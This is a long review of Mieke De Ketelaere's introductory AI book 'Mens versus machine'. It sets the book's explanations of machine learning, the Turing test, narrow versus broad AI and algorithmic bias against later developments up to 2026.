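# Mieke De Ketelaere's "Mens versus machine": an introduction to artificial intelligence for lay readers

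## The book, its author and its intended readers

*Mens versus machine. Artificiële intelligentie ontrafeld* ("Human versus machine: artificial intelligence unravelled") is a Dutch-language introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) by the Belgian engineer Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere. The Flemish publisher Pelckmans published it in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. De Ketelaere wrote it for people without technical training. She explains what AI systems consist of, what they can and cannot do, and what can go wrong with them. She also argues that society has too few "AI translators", generalists who can explain AI to one profession in the language of another.

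Three translations followed in 2021. The English edition, *Wanted: Human-AI Translators. Artificial Intelligence Demystified*, appeared as a 216-page paperback in April and as an e-book in June. The others were the French *Homme versus machine. L'intelligence artificielle démystifiée*, published in May, and the German *Mensch oder Maschine*. The English title replaces the contest between human and machine with a job advertisement, which suits the contents better. Celina Buyle, who advises companies with AI plans at VLAIO, the Flemish government's agency for innovation and enterprise, said in VLAIO's *Podcast Mens versus machine*, recorded in 2022, that despite its title the book is about human *and* machine.

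Part of the English text is free to read. The publisher's preview consists of the table of contents and pages 8 to 21, and it breaks off in the middle of a passage on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine can think. All quotations from the book below come from that preview. For the later chapters the evidence is thinner: their headings, De Ketelaere's interviews, and what people who read the whole book have told about it. (nexxworks, a company that runs innovation tours and bootcamps, also gave away the opening chapter in September 2021, as an e-book with the title *A Manual for AI Translators*.)

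### The author

De Ketelaere, born in 1970, trained as an industrial engineer in Ghent and then took a master's degree in engineering cybernetics at the University of Stuttgart, where she first encountered AI. She writes on her website that her thesis was on predicting energy consumption with neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units, arranged in layers, that learn from data by changing the strength of their connections. Training them was slow in the early 1990s. She told the interview series *bloom* that her fellow students used an IBM 386 and that she worked night shifts in a factory to pay for the faster 486. In *Wanted* (2021), De Ketelaere recalls that a network with eight layers and thirty variables still took three days to train. That left time to drive five hours from Stuttgart to Lake Garda, go windsurfing and come home to a finished result.

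She went from Stuttgart to Auckland, New Zealand, to start a doctorate on AI in health care, but gave it up. Her system advised doctors when to induce labour. By her account, the doctors wanted to schedule births for when they were at work, which the system ignored, so they rejected it. She refused to change it. She describes a clash of interests, and it is hard to see how a better explanation would have settled it, although the episode resembles the book's central problem, that a working system can fail on the way from the laboratory to the people who should use it.

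She then worked in data and analytics for some 25 years, at companies including IBM, Microsoft, SAP and SAS. At SAS, an American maker of analytics software, she headed customer intelligence, the study of customers' data to predict what they will do. In *Eureka! with Mieke De Ketelaere* (2021), an interview with the analytics agency MultiMinds on the day the Dutch edition came out, she is frank about how uncomfortable that job had become: by day she looked for new ways to "get into customers' heads", and in the evening she preached on stage about moral values for handling personal data.

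In 2019 she moved to imec, the Belgian research institute for nanoelectronics and digital technology, as programme director for AI. She was responsible for its AI strategy and, as she puts it on her website, for "translating AI between engineering and business". She held this post when she wrote the book. She began campaigning about the risks of chatbots later, in 2023.

### How the book came about

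*Mens versus machine* may have started with a proposal for a book on how plants communicate through smells. Buyle told this story in the VLAIO podcast, having heard it in another podcast. She said that when De Ketelaere took the proposal to the publisher, the publisher replied that she was not really known as a writer and had better start with a book on her own field. De Ketelaere took some time to think about this, since there were already plenty of books on AI. She decided to write one because she saw that making AI understandable to a mixed public was still far from a matter of course.

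De Ketelaere's account on her own website does not mention the plants, but the story is still plausible. The last chapter is titled "From brain to plant", and Buyle confirms that the smells ended up there, in a small part near the end. In European Science-Media Hub's *Demystifying artificial intelligence* (2022), an interview for the European Parliament's science desk, De Ketelaere also brought up Chanel No. 5 unprompted, saying that the perfume draws on a jasmine smell that plants use to warn other plants of danger. Her interest in the subject is therefore clear, but Buyle's retelling is the only source for the exchange with the publisher.

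De Ketelaere already had the idea for a book to demystify AI when the COVID-19 lockdown began in the spring of 2020, but she stresses that the writing then became "an intense moment of self-reflection". Having spent a decade at SAS, she asked herself whether she had looked too much at the profit that AI systems generate, whether she had thought enough about their impact on people and planet, and whether engineers like her had made enough of an effort to explain AI openly. The book does address the impact on the planet, and Buyle's takeaway from the chapter on hardware was the link between AI and energy consumption. In December 2020, a month after publication, De Ketelaere and her imec colleague Axel Nackaerts also called for an energy label for AI in the Belgian business newspaper *De Tijd*.

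De Ketelaere told MultiMinds that AI had grown so fast that there had been no time to make it comprehensible to anyone except researchers and engineers. Many people therefore found it too complex to deal with, and others expected far too much of it. She called this "complexity bias" and said her main reason for writing the book was to overcome it. She thinks everyone needs at least a notion of what AI is, because otherwise people cannot decide together what they will and will not allow. The book therefore has a political purpose as well as an educational one. This motive is consistent with the lockdown story, which is more about what went into the book than why she started it.

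### One day in 2019

The introduction opens with three scenes from a single weekday, a year before the lockdown.

De Ketelaere and some colleagues from imec are meeting with the management of a Belgian energy supplier. For an hour they have talked about how the company could build a more personal relationship with its customers by using automatic systems and data-driven methods that draw on everything from customer data to smart meters. Then someone from the supplier suggests that "maybe we should do something about AI as well". This confuses the visitors, who have been talking about AI all along without using the term.

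De Ketelaere grants that this was a funny misunderstanding about a word. She nevertheless finds it frightening, because she takes it as a sign that managers who will one day answer for AI systems do not know what these systems are or how engineers build them. The anecdote alone does not establish this. People who listen to an hour of talk about smart meters and customer data without hearing "AI" may have understood the proposal and missed only the label, which was partly the speakers' fault. Her experience is better support, since she adds that this management team was far from unique. The managers in the anecdote still clearly represent the book's intended readers, who have to make decisions about AI but are too far from it to ask the right questions.

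Later that day, back at imec, a member of her team brings in a new result. Their approach shows a theoretical improvement in the accuracy of an AI system, "a small eureka moment" for those who build such systems. De Ketelaere starts to worry about everything the formula leaves out. She wonders whether the improvement matters to the industry that uses the team's algorithms and, if so, whether it is worth the extra cost. She also wonders how anyone could explain it clearly to the outside world, and what happens if it ends up on the internet and somebody uses it for a purpose the team never considered. She has seen well-meaning and somewhat naive researchers make things that later became the basis for software that violates people's privacy. This passage is meant for engineers, and De Ketelaere includes herself among them. She admits that she often gets enthusiastic about a technical advance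 before she notices its social side.

One evening a relative who has watched a debate about AI phones De Ketelaere at home, frightened. The relative asks whether robots will take over our work, whether self-driving cars will go on causing accidents, and who is responsible when they do. The relative also asks about the prejudices that people put into algorithms. De Ketelaere tries to answer every question, but the fear "remained almost palpable". The relative represents citizens, who have to live with these systems but have no say in how companies build them.

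It is an odd scene to put at the front of a book that relies on explanation, because the expert's explanation does not help. Perhaps one phone call was too short, or some of the relative's worries were not misunderstandings. Even for a well-informed person, who pays for a self-driving car's accident is an open question. De Ketelaere does not draw this conclusion from the scene, but she does not believe in calming people with facts about technology either. A few pages later, she writes that engineers alone can never foresee every scenario, so as many disciplines as possible must join the debate.

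### Who should read it

Judging by the three scenes, the book is meant for managers, engineers and citizens. In a diagram a few pages later, De Ketelaere places the AI translator among sociologists, citizens, businesses, technologists, policymakers and governments. She also writes that lawyers need someone to explain AI systems to them before they can write suitable rules.

Pelckmans aimed the book even more broadly. The Dutch edition's blurb addresses anyone who thinks of AI as a *ver-van-zijn-bed-show*, an idiom for something distant that affects other people. It gives three examples from daily life: supermarket leaflets with personal offers, Spotify's song suggestions, and traffic lights that regulate themselves. AI4Belgium, an expert group whose 2019 proposal for a national AI strategy De Ketelaere had contributed to, used the same examples when it invited the public to an online presentation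 in December 2020. According to the announcement, Digital Wallonia's *Mieke De Ketelaere presents her new book ‘Human versus Machine’* (2020), the presentation was for people curious about AI "without it getting too technical". It was free and ran for an hour from nine o'clock on a Friday morning, which probably suited office workers.

In the introduction, though, De Ketelaere describes the book as "a manual for future AI translators", a narrower readership. Citizens need to understand AI well enough to follow the debate and take a position. Translators, as De Ketelaere describes them, must be able to judge whether an algorithm could do harm once it is online, or to tell a management team that AI may not be the best solution for its needs. A book of 216 pages can help citizens a good deal, but it can only give translators a start.

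### Chapters and interviews

De Ketelaere writes that an AI system needs three building blocks: algorithms (the mathematical formulae that enable a computer to learn), data for them to learn from, and hardware to do the calculating. Each has its own chapter, followed by a chapter on automated decisions, one on ethics, and the conclusions. The table lists the chapters of the English edition, the page on which each begins, and a selection of its headings.

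| Chapter | Page | Some of the headings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction: a manual for AI translators | 8 | What is AI?; From narrow to super AI | none listed |
| 1. Algorithms | 30 | Neural networks; Moravec's paradox; Algorithmic bias | Sascha Schubert, Sergey Yablonsky, Sami Mahroum |
| 2. Data | 71 | Health data; GDPR; Solid | Ruben Verborgh, Frederic Pivetta, Jacques Ludik |
| 3. Hardware | 98 | AI accelerators; In the clouds; Tech giants | Filip Pintelon, Tijs Wilbrink, Eric Mejdrich |
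| 4. Automated decisioning | 129 | Is AI stealing our jobs?; Misleading AI; AI in the boardroom | Tobias Grosse-Puppendahl, Stephanie Cox, Ruben Missinne |
| 5. Ethical AI | 160 | The Hippocratic Oath; Ethical guidelines for AI; Asimov's laws | Cécile Huet, Nathalie Smuha, Katleen Gabriels |
| 6. Conclusions: from brain to plant | 189 | The future of AI; Brain chauvinism; Other forms of intelligence | none listed |

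Algorithms get the most room, about forty pages. Hardware gets a surprising thirty or so, slightly more than data. Werner Vanhorebeek, who hosted the VLAIO podcast and describes himself as a complete layman, said he had not seen hardware stressed like that before. The emphasis was natural for De Ketelaere as AI director of imec, an institute that grew out of chip research. She told MultiMinds that she had joined imec because every AI solution would from now on depend on tuning software and hardware to each other.

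Each of the first five chapters ends with three interviews. Judging by the page numbers, the interviews take up about forty pages in all, close to a fifth of the book. Vanhorebeek began his podcast with personal questions to his guest, such as what a typical working day looks like, and said he had borrowed this approach from De Ketelaere's interviews, so hers are presumably about the people as well as their subjects. Some of the interviewees have a direct link to the chapter's content. The interview with the computer scientist Ruben Verborgh comes straight after the pages on Solid, a project by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, which would let people keep their own data and decide who gets access to it. The chapter on ethics ends with Cécile Huet, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and Katleen Gabriels of Maastricht University, so it includes the lawyers, who have no scene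 of their own in the introduction. Gabriels has also contributed to *AI als aanjager van verandering*, a collection from the Royal Flemish Academy (KVAB), with a piece on whether there should be a right to refuse.

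## How the book explains AI and what it says AI cannot do

De Ketelaere defines AI before explaining how it works. She finds "artificial" easy to define and "intelligence" very hard, since philosophers still have no agreed definition and psychologists split it into parts such as analytical, practical and social intelligence, creativity and wisdom. She therefore chooses a practical definition of AI as "computer systems that learn, make decisions and carry them out independently".

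Lay readers can apply this definition by checking each verb against a product they know. A spam filter learns from old mail what junk looks like, decides whether each new message is junk and, if so, moves it out of the inbox. A washing machine runs its programme without help but has learned nothing, so it is not AI, even if it is advertised as such.

The definition probably excludes more than De Ketelaere intended. A system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor doesn't carry anything out, so it falls outside the definition, yet a few pages earlier she counts better diagnoses among the achievements of AI. Celina Buyle fixed this, perhaps without noticing, when she retold the definition in the VLAIO podcast and said that AI can also just propose a decision.

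It is also unclear when the learning has to happen. Most systems learn before anyone uses them and then stop. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game. Learning during use, which many readers will take "learn" to mean, is therefore still quite new.

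### Written rules and learned patterns

De Ketelaere introduces machine learning through the history of AI. The American computer scientist John McCarthy used the term "artificial intelligence" at an academic conference in 1956, and the first systems followed instructions that programmers wrote line by line, such as "if situation A occurs, take action B." Anyone who could read the program could see why it did what it did. But writing the rules took a great deal of time, and for some tasks nobody knows how to write them. Her example is telling dogs from cats in photographs, where a rule based on pointed ears fails because many dogs have them too. Such a system also does nothing in situations its rules don't cover.

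In machine learning, people supply examples instead of rules, and the computer finds the pattern. De Ketelaere sees a huge advantage in this, because the system can respond to new situations. However, it is harder to trace how the system reaches its results, which is known as the black box problem. Its responses to new situations may also make no sense. A network that has only learned to separate dogs from cats will label a photograph of a toaster as one or the other. In such a case, a rule-based system that simply stops may be safer.

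A diagram in the introduction shows how the buzzwords relate. AI is the widest term. Machine learning is one part of AI, and neural networks are one kind of machine learning. Deep learning means learning with neural networks, usually ones with many layers. De Ketelaere adds that people who say "AI" today mostly mean deep learning, because it has been so successful.

The diagram contradicts her definition. It shows machine learning as only a part of AI, which implies that some AI does not learn, but her definition requires learning. A bank's old rule-based credit check would therefore count as AI according to the diagram but not the definition. This matters because the manual is for people who are supposed to explain AI to lawyers, and a lawyer might ask about such a system.

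De Ketelaere also writes that neural networks imitate the human brain, which is true only in a loose sense. Engineers took little from the brain beyond the idea of many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer.

### Three ways of learning, and two ways to get it wrong

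The chapter on algorithms has a heading "Learning in three flavours", and Buyle named three types of learning when her host asked what readers should remember from it. In supervised learning, people label the data, for example by marking which customers left and which stayed, or which photographs show a cat and which do not. The algorithm learns to predict the label. In unsupervised learning, the data has no labels, and the algorithm groups similar cases, such as customers who behaved alike in the past.

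Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Buyle compares it to learning to walk through a doorway, where hitting the wall hurts and stops you, while finding the opening lets you go on. The algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more rewards and fewer penalties. The scheme still fits the large language models behind today's chatbots, which learn first by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, where the text itself supplies the right answer, and then by reinforcement.

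According to Buyle, the book also covers overfitting and underfitting, and how to train, validate and test an algorithm. She leaves the explanation to the book, but the ideas are standard. A model underfits when it is too simple for its task. One that judged cucumbers by length alone would rank a long, crooked one among the best, even in the photographs it had learned from. A model overfits when it learns incidental details of its examples. If all the photographs of one class were taken on a cloudy afternoon, the model might learn to recognise the light, and would then do very well on those photographs but badly on new ones.

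To catch this, developers train the model on only part of the data. They use a second part to compare versions of the model (validation) and keep a third for a final test.

### The cucumber sorter

The book's best example is a machine on a Japanese cucumber farm. Makoto Koike, an engineer from the car industry, was helping his parents on the farm, where his mother sorted the whole harvest by hand into nine classes. De Ketelaere tells the story in two paragraphs, and Sato (2016), a Google employee, gives a fuller account in *How a Japanese cucumber farmer is using deep learning and TensorFlow*. The best cucumbers are straight and thick, with a vivid colour and plenty of prickles. Learning the system takes months, so the family could not simply hire part-time workers for the busiest weeks, when Koike's mother sorted for up to eight hours a day.

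The cucumber sorter has all three of the book's building blocks. For the algorithm, Koike changed a few layers of sample code from TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software. The sample was made for MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. De Ketelaere used a similar example, a handwritten 8, when she explained computer vision to the European Science-Media Hub in 2022. People recognise the digit at once, but a computer receives it as a grid of numbers for shades of grey.

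Koike spent about three months taking 7,000 photographs of cucumbers that his mother had already sorted. Her sorting supplied the labels for training, so this is supervised learning. He trained the system in two to three days on an ordinary Windows computer and ran it on a Linux server and a Raspberry Pi, a small computer for hobby projects.

De Ketelaere divides intelligent behaviour into four steps, which people go through thousands of times a day when they open doors or cut vegetables. A system must process its input into a usable form, understand it by finding patterns, reason its way to a decision, and act. In the sorter, they look like this:

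1. **Processing.** A camera photographs the cucumber, and the software shrinks the picture to 80 by 80 pixels, which makes 6,400 points.
2. **Understanding.** A small network on the Raspberry Pi first checks whether the picture shows a cucumber at all, which deals with the toaster problem. A larger network on the server then looks for the patterns that distinguish the nine classes.
3. **Reasoning.** The system settles on a class.
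4. **Taking action.** The result goes to a small circuit board that controls a conveyor belt, as Arduino (2016), the maker of the board, described on its blog.

The network does very little of the third step, reasoning. De Ketelaere defines reasoning as applying logic to insights to reach a decision, but the network's final layer more or less produces the decision along with the pattern. Her scheme describes what a person does better than what this network does, though it is still useful because it shows this gap. A few pages later, she says that most AI systems of the time could not reason.

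De Ketelaere overstates how well the system worked. She writes that it soon learned the mother's method, automated the task and could classify Japanese cucumbers "extremely well". Koike told Sato that it scored above 95% on test images but only about 70% in real use, so roughly three in ten cucumbers were misclassified. From images of 80 by 80 pixels, it could judge shape, length and crookedness, but not colour, texture, scratches or prickles, and prickles are part of what makes a cucumber premium. These figures are easy to believe because Sato was writing to promote Google's tools and had good reason to present the system favourably.

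Koike suspected that his model had overfit because he had too few photographs. That may be right, but a model that overfits in the usual sense should do poorly on new test images, and his did well on them. Perhaps the test pictures were too similar to the training pictures, and cucumbers on a moving belt in a shed looked different from both. De Ketelaere makes a similar point when she warns that the system might fail on European cucumbers, though the actual sorter had trouble even with local ones.

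### Narrow, broad and super AI

De Ketelaere also uses the sorter as her example of narrow AI, the first of her three levels. Narrow systems do specific tasks, often better than people, but are mostly useless for anything else. Broad AI would carry knowledge from one domain to another, switch between tasks by itself and work smoothly with people and other systems. Super AI would be "an order of magnitude more intelligent than humans", though nobody knows how to measure that. In 2020 she classed the vast majority of systems as narrow and thought broad AI was still a long way off.

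It arrived within six years, at least in part. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a single model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises a calendar, does research on the web, analyses scientific data, builds websites, tests software and handles tasks for which it has had no specific training. OpenAI reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system finds out what to do in unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The model does not fit De Ketelaere's description of narrow AI as a hyper-specialist in one small domain.

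Her claim that AI systems "have no ability to reason" no longer holds. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Because a human expert took part, we cannot tell what Claude would have managed alone, but a proof like this takes more than recognising patterns in pictures.

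AI has not become the dependable colleague that the book's description of broad AI suggests. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) applied the standards they expect of human work, and the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Newer models took part in a second round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the staff standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings mattered.

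The tasks come from one research group, and the people whose jobs were at stake set the standard. Even so, the result is evidence against calling the models narrow. They got a good part of the way on work as different as graphics and research, while a cucumber sorter would score nothing on almost every task. But they are still not good enough to hand in the work without someone correcting it.

### Lions, toddlers and snowmen

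De Ketelaere uses a lion to explain the reasoning that AI lacks. Someone who meets a lion on safari in South Africa understands the danger and leaves, but the same person will stay to look at a lion behind bars in a zoo. She writes that an AI system may recognise pictures of lions very efficiently, but that it is very hard to teach it to understand from the context why one lion is dangerous and the other safe. This was true of the image classifiers of 2020, but it no longer holds for general models, which can explain the difference between photographs of the two scenes because they have learned from text what bars are for as well as what lions look like.

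De Ketelaere says that a system that repeatedly beats us at board games is less intelligent than a toddler outside that context. This is still true of a program that only plays Go, but not of a general model that can write software and discuss the law, except in physical tasks such as walking across a room full of toys.

That exception is called Moravec's paradox, which is also a heading in the chapter on algorithms. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or board games, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The passage under the heading is not in the preview, but the introduction contains the same idea, that opening a door or throwing a ball is easy for us and very difficult for computers. In the podcast, Buyle extended the idea to listening to a story, where people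 also take in the speaker's voice and face.

Something like Moravec's paradox appears even in office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but OpenAI gives its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, as 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The two tests have no common scale, so the comparison is rough. Still, anyone guessing in 2020 which of the two a machine would master first would probably have chosen computer use. The paradox holds in part. Machines can now do many of the easy tasks too, but they learned to do them in an odd order, and they still can't do much physical work.

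In a 2022 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, De Ketelaere used a snowman example that is not in the book's preview. A computer vision system no longer recognises a picture of a snowman when it is turned upside down, although a child would. She concludes that the system has not learned the abstract concept of a snowman. Engineers can fix this failure by adding upside-down pictures to the training data, but that rather supports her point, since a child does not need them. The better evidence against her today is ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of an environment it has never seen. In the same interview she said humans excel at creativity, consciousness, common sense, emotions, abstraction, generalisation and causal reasoning. Abstraction and generalisation can no longer be listed without qualification, and after the Riemann proof creativity is at least doubtful.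 Consciousness is as open a question as it was then because, as Buyle remarked, we hardly know what it is in ourselves.

This leaves super AI, which the book calls science fiction "for the time being". De Ketelaere wrote that it remains unclear whether any AI system will ever surpass human intelligence. This is still unclear for the full range of human abilities, but a system that helps settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 150 years surpasses most human experts in at least one field. Stories of robots taking over the world remain fiction. In 2022 De Ketelaere still called them "so far away from reality" and said she had never seen them start a serious debate.

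### Eugene and the Turing test

The introduction's passage on the Turing test begins with a chat about the rapper Eminem between a judge and a program named Eugene. De Ketelaere writes that Eugene was the first program to pass such a test and, by that measure, the first that was truly "intelligent". The quotation marks suggest that she doubted the measure, but she should also have doubted that Eugene passed.

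The event took place at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. According to the organiser's press release, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), thirty judges each held five rounds of typed conversation, chatting for five minutes per round with a person and a program at the same time. Eugene, one of five programs, posed as a 13-year-old boy and convinced ten judges (33%) that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30%, so nine judges would not have been enough.

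In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber traces that mark to Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Turing did not set it as a pass mark. To pass the test, a machine would have to be so convincing that judges could do no better than guess, but Eugene's judges were right almost 70% of the time. One of them estimated that delays in the system left room for only four or five exchanges with each partner.

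Eugene's methods were also old. Shieber found that it reacted to keywords, turned the judge's sentences around and changed the subject, as the chatbot ELIZA had done in the 1960s. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, and Eugene guessed three. The character's age and foreign background excused such answers. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* quotes Murray Shanahan, who pointed out that the chatbot PARRY had fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972, so Eugene was not the first to pass by Reading's standard. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the thirty judges, accepted the 30% criterion in *Communications of the ACM* but thought the test was more for fun than for science. Eugene runs on stock replies and does not learn, so it is not AI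 under the book's definition.

A much better claim to the first pass of the Turing test dates from 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested four systems on nearly 500 people. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* explains that each interrogator saw a person and a machine on a split screen, knew that one of them was a machine, and had to pick the human after five minutes. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine 50% of the time.

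| System | Share of conversations in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without them | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without them | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person, which meets Turing's criterion, unlike Eugene's 33%. A separate replication gave interrogators fifteen minutes instead of five. GPT-4.5's success depended on instructions to play a character, much as posing as a boy from Ukraine had helped Eugene. Bergen said that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

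## What the book warns of: bias, misuse and unexplained decisions

Most of the book's warnings concern systems far less impressive than the machines of science fiction. In the introduction, De Ketelaere lists people's fears that AI will take their jobs and violate their privacy, that there will be killer robots, and that a super-intelligent machine will take over the world. She worries more about managers who answer for systems they do not understand, and about engineers who look at their work with "a very narrow, technical eye". She writes that large parts of the AI community still believe, wrongly in her view, that technical rules are enough to prevent harm. She also warns enthusiasts that AI has been through decades of disappointment before, and that the money and attention may disappear again if the field does not deal with its ethical and technical contradictions. Six years later, the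 boom has continued even though those contradictions remain.

### Amazon's CV screener

The book illustrates algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness in a system's output, with a program Amazon wanted to use to rate job applicants. In Celina Buyle's retelling on the VLAIO podcast, Amazon trained the program on earlier CVs and on who had got the job and done well. For programmers, these were mostly men, she said, so the program automatically gave women's CVs a negative score.

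Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, first reported the story for Reuters and gives a more complicated account, based on five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs. Applicants got between one and five stars. The models were trained on ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. A woman whose CV contained neither might still have lost out to men who wrote that they had "executed" or "captured" something, since the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs.

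Amazon's hiring models disadvantaged women, although nobody at the company wrote a rule to do so. Nearly all applicants for a programming job list programming languages, so those words hardly help to tell applicants apart, and the models gave them little weight. Hobbies, colleges and turns of phrase could therefore have more influence.

Buyle's version leaves out a step, because a shortage of women in the data does not by itself teach a model to score women lower. If Amazon had hired one in ten applicants of either sex, the word "women's" would have been rare but would have predicted nothing. Perhaps recruiters had rejected women more often and the models learned that preference. Or perhaps the models scored CVs by how closely they resembled the existing ones, so anything unusual lowered the score. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the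 American Civil Liberties Union, describes this second mechanism and considers it "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin's report doesn't establish which it was. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because adding more women's CVs would help against the second cause but not the first, where the added CVs would come with the same biased hiring decisions.

Amazon made the models neutral towards the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, and bias was only one reason. The models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and the results were almost random, so the tool would have been useless even without the bias. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations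 but never relied on them alone. It is therefore unknown whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool.

An employer who asks a general language model to rank CVs today does not repeat Amazon's exact mistake, because the model wasn't trained on the employer's own past hires. But it learned from a vast amount of human writing, and CVs still contain the same clues about who wrote them, so it might disfavour women, favour them, or do neither. The employer can test this by submitting a few thousand CVs twice, once with a women's chess club and once with just a chess club, and comparing the scores.

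### The refused loan

Goodman told Dastin that it could be very hard to sue over automated hiring, because applicants might never learn that the employer had used it. The book gives the example of people who are refused a loan because of an AI algorithm's prediction. They at least know that the bank refused them, but Buyle doubts that they simply accept this. They want to know whether the reason was something they had filled in, or perhaps their medical history.

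A bank that rejects a loan application under a written rule, such as "refuse if repayments exceed 40% of income", can explain the decision by citing the rule. In a neural network, thousands of weights each contribute a little to the result, so the bank's engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to tell the applicant why the loan was refused. This black box problem would remain even if the bank disclosed everything, although it may also have commercial reasons not to.

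The most useful explanation is one that the applicant can act on. If she learns that she would have got the loan with €200 less in monthly repayments, she can pay off her car first and apply again. If the bank counted a debt that she cleared years ago, she can have the record corrected. If the algorithm did use her medical history, she can argue that the bank should not have used it. The law thesis *Artificiële intelligentie (AI) en betekenisvolle transparantie* (2023) makes this part of the definition of meaningful transparency. The information must narrow the gap between what an organisation knows and what the person knows, and it must also allow people to exercise their rights.

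Buyle sees a strong movement towards explainable AI and mentions "white box" models alongside it, but the two are different. A white box model is simple enough to read, like a points system, whereas explainable AI often leaves the black box as it is and adds a second calculation to estimate which inputs mattered most. The estimate can be wrong, so a loan applicant may get a plausible reason that is not the real one. Language models increase this risk because they will produce a fluent reason for anything on request. Loan decisions use a limited set of figures, so a bank could well choose a model that people can read. But nobody has a readable rule for finding a tumour in a scan, and Buyle is right that black boxes work well in some fields.

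### May a health algorithm discriminate?

Few people would defend the penalty for the women's chess club. The answer is less obvious in another of De Ketelaere's examples, again as Buyle retells it. Since men and women have different bodies, may a health algorithm discriminate by setting different conditions for them? Buyle says only that this needs careful thought.

Whether an algorithm should treat men and women differently depends largely on its purpose. Doctors diagnose anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men, so an algorithm with a single threshold would misdiagnose people in one of the two groups. Separate insurance premiums, however, charge a person for the average of a group. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case started by the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats, that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums, even where the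 statistics differ.

Removing sex from the data would therefore be a mistake in much of medicine, even though it seems an obvious lesson from the Amazon case. It would also make one kind of bias harder to detect. If most patients in the training data were men, the algorithm might work less well for women, and its makers would notice only by comparing results by sex.

Belgium's national advisory council for people with disabilities (NHRPH) wants to make such checks compulsory. Its *Positienota artificiële intelligentie en gezondheidszorg* (2026) calls for bias tests before every introduction of a medical AI system, and for central validation like that for medicines. The council is also concerned about who is held responsible. So far, doctors are responsible for their medical decisions, whether or not they use AI. But if using AI becomes the standard of care, a doctor who overrules the system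 may have to justify that decision more than one who follows its mistaken advice.

The health algorithm probably belongs to the book's chapter on ethics (pages 160 to 188). Apart from that example, only the chapter's headings and the names of its three interviewees are public. The longest part, "Four fundamental principles", takes up six pages, but the table of contents does not name the principles. Other headings refer to ethical guidelines, an "incorrect prohibition", the Hippocratic Oath (in which doctors promise not to harm their patients) and the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for robots.

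### Research that others misuse

De Ketelaere worries that someone might use her team's more accurate algorithm for "obscure purposes," and she fears for people's basic rights as well as their privacy. She writes that this would not be the first time, but she does not name a case in the introduction.

Misuse can come about in the same way as the cucumber sorter. Makoto Koike adapted Google's sample code to a purpose its makers had surely never considered, and he didn't have to ask anyone. Other people can do the same with worse intentions. De Ketelaere mentions airport gates that scan travellers' faces. Such a gate compares a face with a passport photo, but the same method can compare every face at a demonstration with a police database, so a researcher who makes face recognition more accurate improves both uses.

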